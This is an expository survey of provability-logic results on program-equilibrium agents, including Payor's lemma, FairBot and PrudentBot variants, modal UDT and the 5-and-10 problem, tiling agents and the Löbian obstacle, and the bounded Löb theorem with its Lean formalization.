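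The difference in depth comes partly from the method. We worked upwards through the ranks to show that ordinary FairBots cooperate, without using the Löb sentence. In that proof we considered only one level at a time, but we assumed that every world has a rank, which is how Löb's axiom enters Kripke models. The Payorian proof doesn't need this assumption, and the author liked that it follows reasoning a person might actually go through.

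### Cooperating because no argument exists

A commenter on Critch's post objected that an agent of this kind would also cooperate if it proved that there is no argument for cooperation, because an implication is true if its premise is false. For the Payorian FairBot, a proof of ¬□A would give a proof of □A → B, whatever the opponent does. Another commenter thought this property was self-destructive and asked why any agent would want it.

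Payor replied that the agent can never find such a proof. If the opponent always defects, we can see from outside PA that it doesn't prove A. But PA cannot prove this, because by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable. The equivalence A ↔ □B supports this reply, since it means the agent cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does. Necessitation and distribution are enough to prove that two Payorian FairBots cooperate, but our proof that they are unexploitable also used □X → □□X.

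The reply assumes that the agent's theory is the one it reasons about. Critch's group theorem allows different theories, and the objection can succeed when they differ. Suppose the first agent uses PA+1, the second uses PA, and the third always defects. PA then refutes E, so □_E E would imply that PA is inconsistent. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it proves ¬□_E E and therefore □_E E → E. The first agent cooperates, and the third exploits it. Critch presents the lemma as a way to construct unexploitable agents. This is right if all the agents use PA and cooperate only when their condition holds, because each condition is then equivalent to □E.

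### PrudentBot without a third agent

PrudentBot checks how its opponent acts against DefectBot. In the discussion of the March post, several people found this choice of test arbitrary and looked for a PrudentBot that considers only its own match. The post's author suggested an agent that simulates its opponent twice, once given a proof that the agent cooperates and once given a proof that it defects:

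A ↔ □(□A → B) ∧ □(□¬A → ¬B).

The author then found that a proof of cooperation with FairBot would need to assume consistency inside the simulated world as well as in the real one, and called the problem apparently fatal. In GL the agent does even worse, because it defects against everyone. An inconsistent theory proves both A and ¬A, so □⊥ implies □A and □¬A. The two conditions therefore imply □(□⊥ → (B ∧ ¬B)), which is equivalent to □¬□⊥ and hence to □⊥. A is also equivalent to □⊥.

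We might try to repair the agent as Barasz and colleagues repaired theirs, by using PA+1 for the second condition:

□(¬□⊥ → (□¬A → ¬B)).

This makes the second condition trivial. A begins with boxes, so □⊥ implies A. A proof of ¬A would therefore give a proof of ¬□⊥, which would mean PA is inconsistent. So PA proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬A, and the second condition always holds. The repaired agent is FairBot again, and it cooperates with CooperateBot.

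Another proposal from the discussion, SharkBot, uses ◇ for the second test:

A ↔ □(□A → B) ∧ ◇(□¬A → ¬B).

Its inventor expected SharkBot to cooperate with itself and with FairBot and to defect against CooperateBot. It does defect against CooperateBot. But every sentence of the form ◇X implies that PA is consistent, so PA never proves that SharkBot cooperates, and FairBot defects against it. Here is the match, with p for SharkBot's action and q for FairBot's:

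| Rank | □(□p → q) | ◇(□¬p → ¬q) | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | false | true |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 or higher | true | true | true | false |

SharkBot cooperates and FairBot exploits it. Against a copy of itself, SharkBot defects at every rank.

All these attempts fail because of a theorem of Barasz and colleagues that we proved earlier. No modal agent that ignores third parties can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. The theorem applies to the new agents even though they mention their own actions, because we can always eliminate those mentions. A successful version would have to consult a third party or interpret □ differently. One participant in the discussion blamed the use of provability to model reasoning and hoped for a better translation. The post's author decided to stop writing modal formulas directly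 and to start from an algorithm that reports the consequences of each available action.

### When GL's assumptions fail

The two FairBots can behave differently only if □ does not obey the rules of GL. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents logics for agents that reason about themselves and contrasts these logics with Critch's approach, which keeps Löb's theorem but not the principle □A → A. The paper leaves open whether agents based on its logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

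The Payorian rule is not always the safer choice in such settings. Suppose a logic has necessitation and □A → A. Against DefectBot, the Payorian FairBot satisfies A ↔ □¬□A. Then A implies ¬□A, and since □A implies A, the logic proves ¬□A. Necessitation gives □¬□A, which is equivalent to A. Applying necessitation again gives □A, which contradicts ¬□A, so a consistent logic with these rules cannot contain this agent. The ordinary FairBot's equation against DefectBot, A ↔ □⊥, leads to no such contradiction.

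#### From proof to probability

The probabilistic case has attracted the most interest. *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where most of this work appeared, gives the lemma's simplicity and a possible probabilistic version as the two reasons to study it. With such a version, agents that are uncertain about each other could cooperate by similar reasoning.

Abram Demski proposed such a version in March 2023 in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*. The language has a symbol P for the probability of a sentence, and □x now means P(⌜x⌝) > c, for a fixed number c between 0 and 1. Demski assumed two rules:

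- If ⊢ a, then ⊢ P(⌜a⌝) = 1.
- If ⊢ a → b, then ⊢ P(⌜a⌝) ≤ P(⌜b⌝).

The first rule gives necessitation. The second gives weak distribution, which says that if ⊢ a → b, then ⊢ □a → □b. Full distribution would let us infer □b from □(a → b) and □a, but this fails for probabilities. Suppose the threshold c is 0.9, a has probability 0.92, and b has probability 0.84 and is true only when a is. Then a → b also has probability 0.92, so a and a → b both pass the threshold but b does not. In general, the two assumptions guarantee only that b has probability above 2c − 1.

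The proof of Payor's lemma uses distribution only in line 2, where it applies it to a theorem, x → (□x → x), so the proof still works with only weak distribution. The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails with only weak distribution because it also needs to distribute □ over implications that are not theorems.

Demski wasn't sure that the rules remain consistent once we add the other usual laws of probability, namely that refutable sentences have probability 0 and that P(a) + P(b) = P(a ∧ b) + P(a ∨ b). A sentence such as λ ↔ P(⌜λ⌝) < ½, which resembles the liar, could cause a contradiction. We can show that the rules are consistent using a sequence of models, each consisting of the natural numbers and an assignment of probabilities. In the first model, every sentence has probability 0. In each later model, a sentence has probability 1 if it was true in the previous model and 0 if it was false.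 The laws for "and" and "or" hold from the second model onwards. If a sentence is true in every model from some point on, then the statement that it has probability 1 is true in every model from the next point on, and the other rules work in the same way. So every theorem is true in all sufficiently late models, and the system is consistent. λ alternates between true and false, so it is neither provable nor refutable.

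These models also show that the two kinds of FairBot differ. Two Payorian FairBots provably cooperate, because our five-line proof uses only necessitation and weak distribution. An ordinary FairBot that plays itself satisfies A ↔ □A. In the first model A has probability 0, so A is false, and it stays false in every later model. The system therefore doesn't prove that FairBot cooperates with itself. But the models contain only the probabilities 0 and 1, so they don't show that the rules suit an agent with real uncertainty.

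#### An attempt with an existing theory of probability

Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to derive necessitation and weak distribution from a system already known to be consistent. The system, due to Paul Christiano and others, assigns probabilities that obey a reflection principle: if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between a and b, then the statement that it does has probability 1. Kumar also assumed that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when the theory proves it, and used this to derive both rules.

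Demski pointed out in a comment that the assumption is false. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L has probability less than 1". If L had probability less than 1, then by reflection the statement that it does would have probability 1, and so would L, which is a contradiction. So L has probability 1, although it is false and unprovable. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused" and saying that readers should not take it literally, but he stood by some of the post's core intuitions.

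Part of the result still holds if we replace provability with probability 1 throughout. Suppose □(□x → x) → x has probability 1, where □ again means "has probability greater than c". If x has probability greater than c, so does □x → x, because x implies it. If x has probability less than c, then by reflection □x has probability 0, so □x → x has probability 1. In both cases □(□x → x) has probability 1 by reflection, and therefore so does x, which rules out the second case. The argument fails only when x has probability exactly c, because the reflection principle does not cover that case.

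Kumar's version for groups gives each agent its own threshold, and everyone cooperates if the probability that the group is trustworthy exceeds the highest one. A commenter extended this to agents that cooperate only with some probability. If each of three agents is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate, the probability that all three do is greater than zero, though it may be small. Demski noted that the conclusion is then only about the agents' probabilities, so we can infer that they will cooperate only to the extent that those probabilities are accurate.

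#### What a probabilistic agent would do

In November 2025, Demski returned to the subject in *Comparing Payor and Löb*. He reads □x as belief in x and □(□x → x) as trust that this belief is reliable. By Löb's theorem, trust and belief are equivalent. This equivalence can't hold for probabilities, because we can be confident that our opinion about x is accurate while thinking that x is very unlikely.

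Demski also considers cooperation based on Löb's theorem fragile, because it can depend on whether an agent reasons in PA or PA+1. An agent that is nearly certain that both theories are sound should hardly care which one it uses. This is a fair criticism of PrudentBot, because two PrudentBots that use different theories may fail to cooperate. It applies less to FairBot, which can cooperate with a FairBot that uses a different theory.

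Critch's agents follow a fixed rule for a known game where cooperation is already defined. Demski wanted a general procedure that would find and bring about good outcomes in any decision problem. With Löb's theorem, an agent can look for a desirable x that it can make true by acting on a proof of x. With Payor's lemma, it would instead act on a proof that x is true if provable. For provability the two procedures are closely related, but the proof of that relation uses Löb's theorem, so it does not carry over to probability. Demski found Payor's lemma the more promising starting point but had not yet derived a decision procedure from it.

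## Can an agent reason about its own choice and its successors?

FairBot looks for proofs about what its opponent will do. An agent can also look for proofs about the consequences of its own actions, and take the action with the best consequences it can prove. Its source code then has to mention both the agent and its environment, which quining makes possible.

### An agent and its environment as equations

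A simple example comes from *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015). The environment is a program U that pays 10 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2. The agent is a program A that can ask an oracle whether PA proves a given sentence. It works as follows:

1. If PA proves "if A takes action 1, U pays 10", take action 1.
2. If PA proves "if A takes action 2, U pays 10", take action 2.
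3. Otherwise, take action 2.

Let a mean that A takes action 1, and u that U pays 10. From the source code of the two programs, PA proves

- a ↔ □(a → u)
- u ↔ a

Substituting a for u gives a ↔ □(a → a), whose fixed point is ⊤. So PA proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

In the environment's equation, a appears outside every box, while in the agent's equation, u appears only inside one. The environment can run the agent to see what it does, but if the agent ran the environment, the environment would run the agent again, and neither would finish. The agent therefore has to reason about the environment's code without running it. The two equations still have exactly one solution, because the cycle of dependence between a and u passes through the agent's box. With more actions and outcomes, we use one letter for each and solve the equations the same way.

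### The choice between 5 and 10 dollars

This agent knows in advance that it wants a payoff of 10. An agent that doesn't know the best possible payoff has to compare its actions. The obvious rule is to find a proof of the form "if I take this action, my payoff is u" for each action, then take the action with the highest u.

Suppose the agent can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. Let t mean that it takes the 10, so that ¬t means it takes the 5. An implication with a false premise is true, so if the agent takes the 5, then "if it takes the 10, its payoff is 0" is true. An agent that found a proof of this implication would take the 5, even though the rule seems certain to choose the 10.

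Löb's theorem shows that such a proof can exist. Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, its payoff is 5, and if it takes the 10, its payoff is 0". Suppose the agent first looks for a proof of X and takes the 5 if there is one. PA then proves that if X is provable, the agent takes the 5. In that case its payoff is 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take the 10. So PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X, which means the agent takes the 5.

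In this environment, X is equivalent to ¬t, because taking the 10 always pays 10. If the agent takes the 10 whenever X is unprovable, its equation is therefore ¬t ↔ □¬t. This is Henkin's equation, and its only solution makes ¬t a theorem.

Vladimir Slepnev built an agent of this kind in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal for how to choose when other programs may contain or predict the agent's decision procedure. Slepnev's agent receives a proof from a separate search program and takes an action if the proof is valid and shows that the action is the best one. The search program looks only for a proof of one statement, X. The program and X have to refer to each other, so both are constructed by quining. The search program can make the agent choose badly even though the agent accepts only valid proofs.

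This could also happen by accident. Suppose the environment performs a long computation before it pays the 10. The natural proof that the 10 is better then gets longer, but the spurious proof can stay short because it doesn't need to include the computation. An agent that looks first at the actions with shorter proofs may therefore find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ends in a payoff of 0 instead, the agent may take the right bill because of a spurious proof.

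In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) explains that the trouble comes from comparing actions. An agent with a fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7, needs only a proof that it will achieve the goal if it takes some action. It then takes that action, which makes the premise true, so it achieves the goal if its theory is sound. But an agent is vulnerable again if it takes the 10 by default and switches to the 5 when it can prove that the 5 pays more. A proof that it gets only 1 if it takes the 10 makes it switch, and the proved conditional is then true only because its premise is false.

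### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov found a repair, which *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) presents. The agent follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves the action leads to. If some action has none, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

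The post calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". The agent never has to carry it out, because if PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent would take one such action, and PA would have proved something false. The step also rules out spurious proofs. PA proves that taking the 10 pays 10. If it also proved that taking the 10 pays 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the 10, which we have just excluded.

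We can see how this works in a rank table. Suppose the agent first checks whether PA proves that it doesn't take the 5 (□t), and then whether PA proves that it doesn't take the 10 (□¬t).

| Rank | □t | □¬t | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | takes the 5, by step 1 |
| 1 | false | true | takes the 10, by step 1 |
| 2 or higher | false | false | takes the 10, by step 3 |

So t is equivalent to ¬□⊥. The agent takes the 10, but PA can't prove that it does. The agent takes each bill at some rank, so PA can't prove a conditional about either bill just by refuting its premise.

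The post at first claimed that a violation would make PA inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that it would only make PA unsound. In our example, either could happen. If PA proved t, it could also prove that the agent takes the 5, and so would be inconsistent. If PA proved ¬t, we could conclude only that it also proves □⊥.

The agent also does well in Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and another box always contains $1,000. If the predictor works by running the agent's code, PA can prove from the environment's code alone that taking only the closed box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so the agent takes only the closed box. However, the agent gives up whenever PA can't prove a payoff for some action. Slepnev noted in the comments that this often happens in games where the players have different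 payoffs.

Löb's theorem gives a reason for playing chicken. Suppose PA can verify that if PA proves an agent doesn't take some action, then the agent doesn't take it. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent doesn't take the action. If the verification doesn't depend on the action's payoff, the agent will refuse the action however high the payoff is.

### Modal updateless decision theory

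Slepnev later defined UDT directly in provability logic, and Benja Fallenstein studied it in the following form. Number the outcomes from best to worst and the actions in a fixed order. Let Aᵢ mean that the agent takes action i, and Uⱼ that outcome j occurs. For each outcome j in turn, modal UDT goes through the actions and takes the first action i for which it finds a proof of Aᵢ → Uⱼ. If it finds no such proof for any outcome and action, it takes a default action.

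This agent has no separate step for playing chicken. A spurious proof that an action is bad doesn't matter if the agent finds a proof of a better outcome first. A spurious proof that an action is good can't mislead the agent either. The agent takes that action, and the good outcome follows because PA is sound.

In the choice between the bills, suppose the agent considers the 5 before the 10. It first asks whether PA proves that taking the 5 pays 10. Since taking the 5 pays 5, this amounts to asking whether PA proves t, and if so the agent takes the 5. Otherwise it finds the proof that taking the 10 pays 10, and takes the 10. So its equation is

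t ↔ ¬□t.

This is the Gödel equation, and its solution ¬□⊥ is true. Searching from the best outcome down replaces Henkin's equation with Gödel's, and the agent now takes the 10.

#### When it is optimal

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT does well on problems that are fair in the sense that the outcome depends only on what the agent does. A decision problem gives a formula Pⱼ(a₁, …, aₘ) for each outcome j, where aᵢ means that the agent takes action i. For any agent, GL proves that exactly one of the outcomes occurs. The problem is provably extensional if, for each j,

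GL ⊢ (a₁ ↔ b₁) ∧ … ∧ (aₘ ↔ bₘ) → (Pⱼ(a₁, …, aₘ) ↔ Pⱼ(b₁, …, bₘ)).

Every problem that mentions the agent's actions only outside boxes meets this condition.

**Optimality theorem.** For every provably extensional decision problem, there is a true letterless sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA + φ, gets the best outcome that any agent described by letterless sentences can get.

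*Proof.* Let f(i) be the outcome for an agent that always takes action i, and let φ state all these outcomes, one for each action. Since the problem is extensional, any agent that takes action i gets f(i), so the best possible outcome is the best of the f(i). Call it j, and let i be the first action that leads to it. PA + φ proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, so the search ends at this pair or earlier. If it ended earlier, at action i′ and outcome j′, the agent would take i′ and, since PA + φ is sound, get j′. Then f(i′) = j′, so either j′ is better than the best possible outcome or i′ is an earlier action that leads to j. Both are impossible. ∎

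Since φ is true and letterless, it is true at every rank from some n upwards. PA+n therefore proves it, and we can use PA+n instead of PA + φ. But the right n depends on the problem, and no modal decision theory T is optimal on all provably extensional problems. For any T, we can use the fixed-point theorem to construct an "evil" problem that contains a letterless description of what T does on that same problem. An agent that acts differently from T gets the best outcome, and an agent that acts like T gets the second best, so T always gets the second best. The problem is extensional because it mentions the agent's actions only outside boxes. Giving T a stronger theory solves this problem, but there is another evil problem for the stronger T.

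#### A problem on which it fails

Fallenstein also found a failure that is harder to excuse. There are two actions:

- Action 2 always leads to the middle outcome.
- Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst.

An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome. If modal UDT searches for proofs in PA and considers action 1 first, its choices are:

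| Rank | Action | □¬A₁ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | true | worst |
| 1 | 2 | false | middle |
| 2 or higher | 2 | false | middle |

At rank 0 every boxed sentence is true, so the agent takes action 1. At rank 1 it can't use "action 1 leads to the best outcome", because that sentence is false at rank 0. But "action 2 leads to the best outcome" is vacuously true at rank 0, where the agent doesn't take action 2, so at rank 1 it takes action 2. From rank 2 up, the only proof it finds is that action 2 leads to the middle outcome. So the agent takes action 2, although action 1 would have been better.

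The agent takes action 1 only at rank 0, where PA is inconsistent and action 1 leads to the worst outcome. PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. The agent has no sign that this result is misleading, because PA proves exactly one outcome for each action.

The optimality theorem doesn't apply because the agent's action appears inside a box in the problem. Fallenstein expected that the problem was not provably extensional but had not checked. We can confirm that it isn't by comparing an agent that always takes action 1 with one that takes it if ¬□⊥ holds. At rank 1 both take action 1, but the first gets the best outcome and the second the worst. If the agent searches in the stronger theory PA+1, it takes action 1 at every rank and gets the best outcome. But it fails again if the problem also depends on what PA+1 proves.

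Newcomb's problem causes similar trouble if the predictor fills the closed box only when PA proves that the agent will take that box alone. Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a program to calculate what modal UDT does, and running it revealed a mistake in a proof they had worked out on a whiteboard. If the agent considers one-boxing before two-boxing, its choice changes several times at low ranks, and from rank 4 upwards it finds no useful proof and takes its default action. The closed box is then empty, so the agent gets at most $1,000.

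### Why can't an agent trust a successor like itself?

Some actions create another agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such actions in their 2013 paper on tiling agents, which approve successors of their own kind. An agent in the paper takes an action b only after proving b → G, where G means that the agent achieves its goal.

Suppose such an agent uses a theory S and considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. It knows that the successor will take an action b only if S proves b → G. To conclude that the action will achieve the goal, it needs

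□(b → G) → (b → G).

By Löb's theorem, S proves this only if it already proves b → G. The agent can therefore trust its successor only with actions it can check itself in advance, which defeats the purpose of leaving decisions to a successor. This limitation is called the Löbian obstacle. A stronger theory can prove a weaker one sound, but then each generation must use a weaker theory than the last.

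*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, also by Slepnev, reduces the problem to a toy version. A program X answers two kinds of question: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program in every chain of accepted successors that starts from X. Three simple programs win:

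- one that accepts no successors
- one that accepts only exact copies of itself
- one that accepts Y if PA proves that Y is a winner

The last of these doesn't accept itself. We might try to fix this in the style of FairBot, by letting X accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, so is Y". X then accepts itself, but it also accepts every other program. Let Z be the quoted sentence, and suppose Z is provable, so X accepts Y. If Y is a winner, Z is true. If Y is a loser, X has accepted a loser and is a loser too, so Z is again true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □Z → Z, and by Löb's theorem it proves Z.

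Slepnev's solution counts the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, neither can Y. The previous argument now fails for a Y that refuses chocolate, because Y loses in one step and X doesn't. X accepts itself, and we can show by induction on n that it wins, provided PA is sound.

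### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor returned to the chocolate problem in *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025). Let good(X) mean that X is a winner in Slepnev's sense. Payor's first agent, Bot, says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if and only if □good(Y). For Bot to accept itself, PA would have to prove

□good(Y) → good(Y)

for every Y. If Y refuses chocolate, good(Y) is equivalent to ⊥, so PA would prove □⊥ → ⊥, its own consistency. Bot therefore rejects itself.

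Payor changed what the agent has to prove. Instead of proving that all later programs are safe, it proves that whenever one of them accepts a successor, there will be a proof that the successor is safe. The new condition is

good\*(X) ↔ X says yes to chocolate, and for every Y, if X accepts Y, then □good\*(Y).

The new agent, Bot\*, says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if and only if □good\*(Y). If we substitute Bot\* for X, the second part of good\*(X) becomes "for every Y, if □good\*(Y), then □good\*(Y)", which is a tautology. So PA proves good\*(Bot\*), and Bot\* accepts itself.

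The definition of good\* refers to good\* itself, but only inside □. Payor calls good\* a modal fixed point. The modal fixed-point theorem doesn't cover this equation, because the equation contains a quantifier over programs, but the diagonal lemma with an extra variable gives a formula that satisfies it. A commenter objected that such an equation usually has infinitely many solutions, so Bot\* might trust only agents built from the same solution. The commenter later withdrew the objection because all the solutions are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem, as in the uniqueness proof for modal equations.

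#### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on the soundness of PA. Suppose good\*(X) holds and X accepts Y. Then PA proves good\*(Y), but to conclude that Y takes the chocolate, we also need good\*(Y) to be true. We have to move from provability to truth in the same way at every later step in the chain. We can assume that PA is sound when we reason about Bot\* from outside, but PA cannot prove its own soundness.

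Bot\* therefore proves something weaker than its own safety, which is how it gets past the Löbian obstacle. Let N be a program that refuses the chocolate. Let R₁ take the chocolate and accept only N, let R₂ take it and accept only R₁, and so on. Then good\*(N) is equivalent to ⊥, good\*(R₁) to □⊥ and good\*(R₂) to □□⊥. Bot\* accepts none of these programs, but proving that it rejects Rₖ requires proving ¬□ᵏ⁺¹⊥. No theory PA+n proves this for every k, so none of them proves good(Bot\*).

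Payor also argued that Bot\* accepts every successor that Bot accepts, and that it accepts Bot itself. The argument uses Löb's theorem, but one step also requires that whenever X accepts Y, PA can prove that it does. Ordinary programs meet this condition because PA can check any run that ends in "yes", but agents that consult a provability oracle may not. For example, let Y take the chocolate only if PA is consistent and accept no successors. Let X always take the chocolate, accept Y only if PA is consistent, and accept no other successor. PA proves good(X), so Bot accepts X. But PA can't prove that Y takes the chocolate, so good\*(X) is equivalent to □⊥ and Bot\* rejects X. If we allow such agents, Bot\* rejects Bot too.

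Payor gave another safe agent that Bot\* rejects. It accepts Y if PA proves that PA proves good\*(Y). Approving this agent would require PA to prove □□⊥ → □⊥, which it doesn't. DoubleBot's extra box caused the same problem for PrudentBot.

Payor credited another LessWrong user with proposing the construction 13 years earlier. He described it as brittle because it depends on being able to add another layer of proof just before the next proof search. He wanted a theory in which this kind of trust follows from general principles, so that nobody has to design it by hand for each problem.

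Another commenter suggested accepting successors that are only very likely to be safe, as long as the risks shrink fast enough that the whole chain remains safe with high probability. Payor replied that a high probability is reassuring only if we have reason to trust the probability distribution, and he still expected that a purely logical solution was possible. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes the probabilistic route. It credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would approve such successors, for several versions of updateless decision theory.

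## What remains when proof search is bounded?

A program on a real computer cannot search for proofs forever, so FairBot needs a search limit. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem in which every proof has a length limit. This result explains why two FairBots with the same limit still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

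### What each step costs

Let □ₖA mean that A has a proof of at most k symbols. A computer can decide whether □ₖA holds by checking every string of at most k symbols. (Limiting the number of lines instead would not make this search finite, because a single line can have any length.) PA can verify the result of this finite check, so for any particular k and A it proves either □ₖA or ¬□ₖA.

When proof search is bounded, the corresponding Gödel sentence becomes provable. Let □ₖ mean "provable in PA with at most k symbols". For each k, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Gₖ such that PA ⊢ Gₖ ↔ ¬□ₖGₖ. Gₖ is true, because otherwise PA would prove a false sentence. Every proof of Gₖ therefore has more than k symbols. This can be verified in PA by checking the finitely many strings of at most k symbols, so PA proves ¬□ₖGₖ and hence Gₖ.

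The derivability conditions still hold, but each one now makes proofs longer. Here lg k is the base-2 logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of binary digits in k. The term c is a constant, and e(k) is the number of symbols PA needs to verify a proof of k symbols.

| Step | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A | If A has a proof of k symbols, □ₖA has a proof of e(k) symbols |
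| Distribution | □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | Proofs of A → B and A with a and b symbols give a proof of B with a + b + c symbols |
| Condition 3 | □A → □□A | □ₖA → □ₙ□ₖA, where n = e(k) |
| Substituting a number | From ∀x A(x), infer A(k) | A proof of ∀x A(x) with N symbols gives a proof of A(k) with about 2N + lg k symbols |

### The bounded Löb theorem

Critch's theorem applies to extensions of PA that meet some further conditions. The system must have a numeral for each number k that uses at most a constant multiple of lg k symbols. PA's usual numerals, such as 0′′′, are too long, so we now use a version of PA with binary numerals. The system must also allow abbreviations, so that a proof needs to contain a long expression in full only once. Critch did not prove a bound on e, but expected it to grow only linearly in practical theorem provers.

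**Bounded Löb theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than e(c lg k) for every constant c. If PA proves □ₙp(k) → p(k) for all k, with n = f(k), then there is a number k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

For FairBot we need only f(k) = k. The proof uses two smaller limits, g and h, which also depend on k. We choose them so that g grows faster than lg k, h grows faster than e(g), and k grows faster than h. For example, if e(n) is n¹⁶, g can be (lg k)² and h can be √k, rounded down.

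The diagonal lemma with an extra variable gives a formula ψ(k) that satisfies line 1 below. Inside the box, ψ(k) stands for the sentence obtained by replacing the variable with the numeral for k. PA can compute this sentence's Gödel number from ⌜ψ⌝ and k. Each line is a single theorem of PA about all sufficiently large k.

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason | What has to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)) | diagonal lemma | |
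| 2 | □_g ψ(k) → (□_h □_g ψ(k) → □ₖp(k)) | line 1, necessitation, distribution | g + h + c lg k < k |
| 3 | □_g ψ(k) → □_h □_g ψ(k) | condition 3 | e(g) < h |
| 4 | □_g ψ(k) → □ₖp(k) | lines 2 and 3 | |
| 5 | □ₖp(k) → p(k) | assumption | |
| 6 | □_g ψ(k) → p(k) | lines 4 and 5 | |
| 7 | ψ(k) | lines 1 and 6 | |
| 8 | □_g ψ(k) | line 7, necessitation, substitution | c lg k < g |
| 9 | p(k) | lines 6 and 8 ∎ | |

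The argument is the usual proof of Löb's theorem with a check at each step that the proofs stay within their limits.

The published proof had a gap. According to Levine, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found it in July 2026 while checking an open problem, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis the same month. Levine says the theorem requires "internal domination", which probably means that the inequalities in the last column must be provable in PA, not just true, because the proof inside PA uses them. If f(k) is k and e is a polynomial, PA can prove them, so the sketch above works for FairBot.

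### Why two bounded FairBots cooperate

FairBotₖ cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell call this agent DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

Let p(k) mean that FairBotₖ cooperates with a copy of itself. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find one and cooperate. PA proves this implication, □ₖp(k) → p(k), for all k at once. The bounded Löb theorem then implies that FairBotₖ cooperates with itself for every k above some k̂. If k is too small for p(k) to have such a proof, both copies defect.

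Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots with a very high limit would do. All of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The usual reasoning for defection is the regress we saw with the unbounded FairBots, where each copy waits for the other, so both search until they reach the limit and defect.

A proof of cooperation does not have to follow both searches step by step. The proof above uses only the fact that a search succeeds if there is a proof to find, and it treats k as a variable. It therefore has a fixed length N, and applying it to a particular k adds only a constant multiple of lg k symbols. For k = 10¹⁰⁰, the numeral for k has 333 binary digits. If k is large enough, the resulting proof is far shorter than k symbols, so a search through all proofs of at most k symbols will find it.

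It is less clear how large k has to be. With e(n) = n¹⁶ and our choice of g, the condition e(g) < k becomes (lg k)³² < k, which fails for every k from 3 to 2²⁵⁶ and holds for every larger k. This threshold depends on our proof of the theorem, and the real one may be much lower. Levine lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of a sentence P can be if □P → P has a k-symbol proof. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would let us calculate a sufficient limit.

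The code of FairBotₘ contains its proof limit, m, so if m is enormous compared with n, FairBotₙ can't write down the sentence it has to prove. Critch therefore lets each agent raise its limit according to the length of its opponent's code. If the increase is large enough, any two such agents cooperate once both of their basic limits exceed some threshold. Their code can be completely different, as long as PA proves that each agent cooperates if it finds a proof within its limit that the other does.

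### The proofs in Lean

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues published a version of this theory in Lean 4, based on Saitou and Noguchi's library. Their version covers one system, PA with binary numerals and two extra symbols for the actions C and D. They replace the linear bound on e with a weaker one that they prove, a polynomial of degree 16. The weaker bound is enough because the proof of the bounded Löb theorem applies condition 3 only to proofs of length g, which is a power of lg k, and any fixed power of lg k is less than k once k is large enough.

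The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Proving condition 3 with its polynomial bound took 96,000 of those lines. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents wrote most of the code in about two months. Lean checks every proof, so a reader who trusts Lean and the library needs to check only ten definitions.

The library covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program's match against itself. Lean proofs settle 69 of these matches. They show, for instance, that FairBotₖ defects against CupodBotₖ (CupodBot with search limit k), which had been an open problem from 2022. In the unbounded theory, the fixed-point calculation was enough to give the answer, but in the bounded case the proofs must also be short enough to fit within the search limit.

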